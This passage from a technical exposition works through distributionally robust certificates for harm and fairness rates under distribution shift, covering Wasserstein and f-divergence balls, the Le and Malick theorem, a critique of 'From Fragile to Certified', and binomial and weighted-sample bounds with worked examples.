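With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as many cases. A better proof can't improve this rate, because for any P with a density, the average distance between P and P_n itself shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d). It shrinks this slowly because a finite sample leaves most of a high-dimensional space empty, and the mass of P there has to move to the nearest observed case.

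In the earlier Wasserstein example, an average move of r raised the harm rate by √(0.4r), so a radius of 0.40 takes the rate from 5% to 45% before any allowance for shift. Even a radius of 0.01 takes it to 11.3%, an increase of 6.3 percentage points, while Hoeffding's margin for the same 10,000 cases is only 1.2 points.

Once the ball covers P, the developer can allow for shift by adding the shift radius r to r_n, as in the previous section. The worst case over the larger ball is then a shift certificate. If r = 0.05 and r_n = 0.40, the total radius is 0.45, and nearly nine-tenths of it is for sampling error.

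### Bounds that avoid the dimension

Bounding the mean of one harm under P takes a much smaller radius than making the ball contain P. If the harm changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving the sample by an average of r can raise its mean harm by up to L·r, so the worst case over the ball behaves like the sample mean plus a penalty. The penalty only has to exceed the difference between the mean harm on P_n and on P, which shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension.

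Gao developed this link between Wasserstein balls and penalties in 2022. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, explain that most such results bound the harm on P only up to an error term that vanishes as n grows. Exact bounds existed for special cases such as linear regression. Le and Malick's theorem has no error term and covers a wide range of models, including neural networks.

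They measure the size of the ball by a cost budget b, which equals r if the cost is distance and r² if it is squared distance. If b exceeds α/√n, for a constant α, and n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst-case loss over the ball around P_n is at least the mean loss on P, for every model in the class. The proof has four steps:

1. Write the worst case as the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λb + 𝔼[φ_λ], where φ_λ(z) is the largest value of loss(z′) − λ·cost(z, z′) over all z′.
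2. Note that φ_λ is an ordinary function of a single case. Its means under P_n and P therefore differ by an amount of order 1/√n, whatever the dimension of the data.
3. Show that the best λ stays above some positive number λ_low. Dividing the difference in means by λ then turns it into a change in the budget of at most α/√n.
4. Conclude that the worst case around P_n with budget b is at least the worst case around P with budget b − α/√n.

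The inequality in step 4 is a shift certificate. Le and Malick state their theorem only for P, but a developer can cover shifts with a transport cost of up to b₀ by using the inequality with a budget of b₀ + α/√n. The proof establishes the inequality up to a maximum budget, which depends on the transport cost of moving every case to the point of highest loss. The earlier *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) also reports that such guarantees can cover shifts at testing, but it needs stronger assumptions, such as squared distance as the transport cost and differentiable losses.

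The 1/√n rate has a large constant, α. If losses lie between 0 and 1, λ_low is 1 and δ is 0.05, Le and Malick's formula gives an α of about 197, even without the term for the complexity of the model class. With 10,000 cases, α/√n is about 2.0, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 390 million cases. The complexity term grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so larger models need even more cases.

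The value of λ_low is also unknown in general. Le and Malick prove that it exists and give estimates for linear and logistic regression. For logistic regression, their estimate falls exponentially as the data and the coefficients grow. They expect that using the structure of particular models would give better constants. The theorem explains why modest radii can be enough, but until someone works out better constants, it rarely gives a developer a usable number.

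### What the Wasserstein fairness theorem certifies

*From Fragile to Certified* applies this theory to group fairness. Le and Malick require continuous losses, but a yes-or-no decision jumps at the boundary, so the proof replaces the jump with a steep ramp. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the worst-case disparity over the ball around P_n is at least the disparity on P for every model in the class.

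The theorem's inequality is a bound on P and involves no shifted distribution, although the text introduces the theorem as a bound on the worst-case disparity under shift.

A companion proposition does involve a ball around P. It shows that

worst case around P_n at radius r ≤ worst case around P at radius r + α/√n.

This bounds the computed value from above, so it limits how conservative the certificate can be but doesn't make it valid under shift. A procedure that always reported the smallest possible disparity would also satisfy the bound. The paper adds that, "equivalently", a developer can enlarge the radius by α/√n so that the computed worst case exceeds the one around P. This second claim is the reverse inequality and doesn't follow from the first.

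The advice has a sound basis under Le and Malick's assumptions, because step 4 of their proof supplies the missing inequality. Those assumptions include a finite, continuous cost, whereas *From Fragile to Certified* assigns an infinite cost to changing a person's group or outcome. The paper's sample-size condition also compares the radius r with α/√n, while Le and Malick's condition applies to the budget. The two conditions agree when the cost is distance. For squared distance, which the paper uses in its main numerical test, the condition should involve r², which is much smaller than r for small radii.

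The paper gives no numerical value for α, only a formula in its appendix. The formula includes an unspecified λ₀ and a term proportional to 1/r, so the smallest radius it permits shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Dropping every term that contains λ₀ still gives a minimum sample size. For two equally large groups, a model with ten parameters, distance as the cost and the formula's remaining constants set to 1, a radius of 0.1 requires at least 185 billion records. The condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary.

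Much smaller samples seem to work in practice. In one test, the authors drew 1,000 records from a dataset of home-equity credit applications, trained a support vector machine on them and computed the worst-case disparity at a radius of 0.01. Over 10,000 repetitions, the computed value typically exceeded the model's disparity on the full dataset. The test supports the bound on P at a radius far below the one the theorem requires, but it included no shifted population.

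### Why f-divergence balls around the sample miss P

P_n gives probability 1/n to each observed case and none to anything else. If a feature such as blood pressure is continuous, P gives zero probability to each exact value, and therefore to the whole set of observed cases. No reweighting of the sample can produce P, and the χ² and Kullback-Leibler divergences of P from P_n are infinite. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and a ball of that radius contains every distribution. Liu and colleagues state the general result that an f-divergence ball around P_n contains either no continuous distribution or all distributions.

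Coverage is possible if the data can take only k values. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence is reversed to measure P_n relative to P, a classical theorem bounds the probability that it exceeds ρ by (n + 1)^k · exp(−ρn). For a fixed model, the fairness constraints defined at the start depend only on a person's group, true outcome and decision. With two groups, these form a table of eight cells, and the theorem gives a radius of 0.0077 for 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05. With 100 cells, the radius is 0.092.

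The empirical likelihood approach of Duchi and colleagues requires the ball to contain only some reweighted sample with the same mean harm as P, not P itself. The ball's radius is proportional to 1/n, and it doesn't contain P if P is continuous. If the failure rate is 5.0% in a sample of 10,000 and 5.3% in P, the ball of radius 0.00027 contains a reweighted sample with a rate of 5.3%, so the bound holds. Duchi and colleagues prove that the confidence level becomes exact as n grows. The developer doesn't need to estimate the variance separately, and the result extends to some kinds of dependent data. However, the bound applies only to P and doesn't allow for shift.

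The method can fail badly for rare harms because its confidence level is only approximate in finite samples. If a tumour classifier misses none of 2,000 malignant cases, every reweighting of the sample also has a miss rate of zero, whatever the radius. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the miss rate, and allowing for a χ² shift of radius 0.1 raises the bound to 1.4%.

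Balls around P_n can also fail when the developer uses the same data to choose the model. Liu and colleagues construct an example with a single variable distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. For any Kullback-Leibler radius, they find a continuous loss for which some decision is certain to have a higher expected loss under P than the ball's worst case. The decisions are so varied that one of them always has low loss at every observed point and high loss in between, where reweighting the observed points puts no probability.

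Their remedy is to smooth the ball by letting the sample move slightly before it is reweighted. With a Lévy-Prokhorov smoothing of size ε, the chance that the bound fails for any decision is at most

(8/ε)^N · exp(−ρn),

where N is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the space of possible data. For the single variable above and ε = 0.1, N is 20, and 10,000 cases require a ρ of about 0.009. For a ten-dimensional unit cube, N exceeds a trillion and the required ρ is over a billion. The method needs no limit on the complexity of the model, but the dimension of the data returns through N. The guarantee is again a bound on P.

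Duchi and Namkoong use a fixed radius to represent shift. They study how close the worst-case loss of a model trained against the ball around P_n comes to the lowest achievable worst-case loss around P. If f(t) grows like t^k for large t, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to a logarithmic factor, where k* = k/(k − 1). The rate is the usual n^(−1/2) for χ², where k = 2, but slows to n^(−1/3) for k = 1.5 and n^(−1/5) for k = 1.25. With 10,000 cases, these rates equal 0.01, 0.046 and 0.16.

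Matching lower bounds show that no other training method can guarantee a faster rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate is slower when f grows slowly, because a few cases can then take very large weights and the worst case depends on rare high losses that a sample may miss. Kullback-Leibler is the limit k = 1, for which the formula gives no rate. These results compare the trained model with the best one, but they don't show that its worst case is below τ.

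### One model and held-out data

Much of this difficulty comes from asking for a guarantee that covers a whole distribution or every model in a class, and a certificate for one finished model doesn't need to cover either.

For 100 failures in 2,000 held-out cases and a χ² radius of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality led to a certificate of 16.2% in an earlier section. An exact binomial bound on the failure rate p is tighter. It puts p at no more than 5.9% with 95% confidence, and the certificate becomes

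0.059 + √(0.1 × 0.059 × 0.941) ≈ 13.3%.

This is a shift certificate. The calculation uses only the failure rate, so the dimension of the data and the size of the model do not matter. The table shows how the certificate changes with sample size when 5% of the held-out cases fail.

| Held-out cases | Upper bound on p | Certificate for a χ² radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| 2,000 | 5.9% | 13.3% |
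| 8,000 | 5.4% | 12.6% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 11.9% |

At 2,000 cases, sampling error adds 1.4 percentage points to the certificate and the shift adds 6.9.

Two shortcuts give certificates that are too low. One is to draw the ball of radius 0.1 around P_n. This gives 11.9%, and the result falls below the true worst case whenever the sample contains fewer failures than expected under P, which happens about half the time. The other is to add the sampling radius of 2.7/2,000 to the shift radius, but the total of 0.10135 still gives 11.9%. A ball around this sample would need a radius of about 0.146 to reach 13.3%.

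When harm can take many values, the bound needs one more step. The exact χ² formula given earlier takes a minimum over η, but any η yields a valid bound, so the developer can pick η on the training data and use the held-out data to bound only the mean of the squared excess (H − η)₊². Suppose harm lies between 0 and 1, η is 0.2, and the squared excess averages 0.01 over 2,000 held-out cases. Without sampling error, the worst-case mean harm at ρ = 0.1 would be at most 0.30. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.0275 on the mean squared excess, which raises the certificate to 0.37.

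The same method removes the dependence on dimension from Wasserstein certificates for a fixed model. For an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius r, the worst-case failure rate is the share of cases that fail or lie within r of a failure. If 100 of 2,000 held-out cases fail and another 60 lie within r of a failure, the observed share is 8.0% and the exact 95% upper bound on the true share is 9.1%. The developer has to compute each case's distance to the nearest failure, or a lower bound on it, which can be hard when the model is a neural network. For the average-distance ball, the developer chooses λ using the training part and uses the held-out part to bound the mean of φ_λ.

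Fairness gaps combine several rates, which makes the sampling error larger. Suppose a model approves 52% of 1,000 held-out people in one group and 50% of 1,000 in the other. Hoeffding's inequality for a difference adds 6.1 percentage points to the 2-point gap. If each group may shift by a χ² divergence of up to 0.0025, the bound of Chen and colleagues adds at most √(0.25 × 0.0025) = 2.5 points per group. This shift term needs no sampling allowance because the variance of an approval cannot exceed 0.25. The certified upper bound on the gap is 13.1 points, and almost half of that is sampling error.

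The cell-by-cell Hellinger certificates of Kang and colleagues need a separate confidence interval for each statistic of each cell. These intervals describe P, so computing the certificate from their least favourable values gives a shift certificate. The intervals are wide because each cell contains fewer cases and the failure probability δ is divided among them. With four cells, a yes-or-no loss and 2,000 cases, a developer has to bound an error rate and a population share for each cell, which makes eight numbers. For a cell with 100 cases, Hoeffding's inequality at a failure probability of 0.05/8 adds 16 percentage points to the observed error rate, compared with 2.7 points for the overall rate at 0.05. Dividing the population into cells helps only if the better description of the shift tightens the certificate more than the wider intervals loosen it.

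### Weighted samples under demographic shift

If only the group shares change, no ball is necessary, but the weights that correct for the change make the sample less informative. For a rare harm that is about equally common in every group, n weighted cases are worth roughly

n / (1 + χ²)

cases drawn directly from the shifted population, where χ² is the divergence between the old and new shares. At the upper end of the Adult interval the divergence is 0.52, so 10,000 held-out records are worth about 6,600.

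Small groups make the loss much worse. The Brazilian intervals allow the smallest racial group to grow from 0.2% of students to 30.1%. At those shares, 1 + χ² is about 46. If a developer holds out half of the 43,303 records, the effective sample size is only about 470, because about 43 members of that group each have a weight of 150.

Student's t-test is unreliable with so few influential records. Suppose a model harms 5% of this group and nobody else, which makes its harm rate in the shifted population 1.5%. In about 11% of samples, none of the held-out members of the group is among those harmed. Every weighted harm is then zero, so the estimated standard deviation and the upper bound are also zero, and the test passes the model at any limit. With a limit of 1%, the test's failure probability is therefore at least 11%, when it should be at most 5%. Giguere and colleagues' advice to avoid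 approximate intervals with very small datasets therefore also applies to large datasets in which a small group gets a large weight.

Shifty's bound leaves out the error in the estimated weights, which can also matter. For an unconditional rate, this error matters little if the estimated training shares come from the same held-out records, because they cancel and leave Σ_t q_t·ĥ_t, where ĥ_t is the observed harm rate in group t. If they come from a separate sample of the same size, the smallest group's estimated share is typically off by about 15%, and so is its contribution to the estimated harm. With 10,000 records from Adult, the corresponding error is only 1.4%. For conditional rates, the t-test also leaves out the error in estimating how many people in each group count toward the rate.

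For an unconditional rate, a developer can avoid both the normal approximation and the weights by computing an exact binomial bound on each group's harm rate, dividing δ among the groups. The certificate is then the largest value of Σ_t q_t·(bound for group t) over the permitted shares. In the Brazilian example, if none of the held-out students is harmed, the bound for the smallest group is 10.2% and the certificate is 3.1%. That is about twice the true rate of 1.5%, but the developer no longer certifies a model just because 43 records happened to contain no harm.
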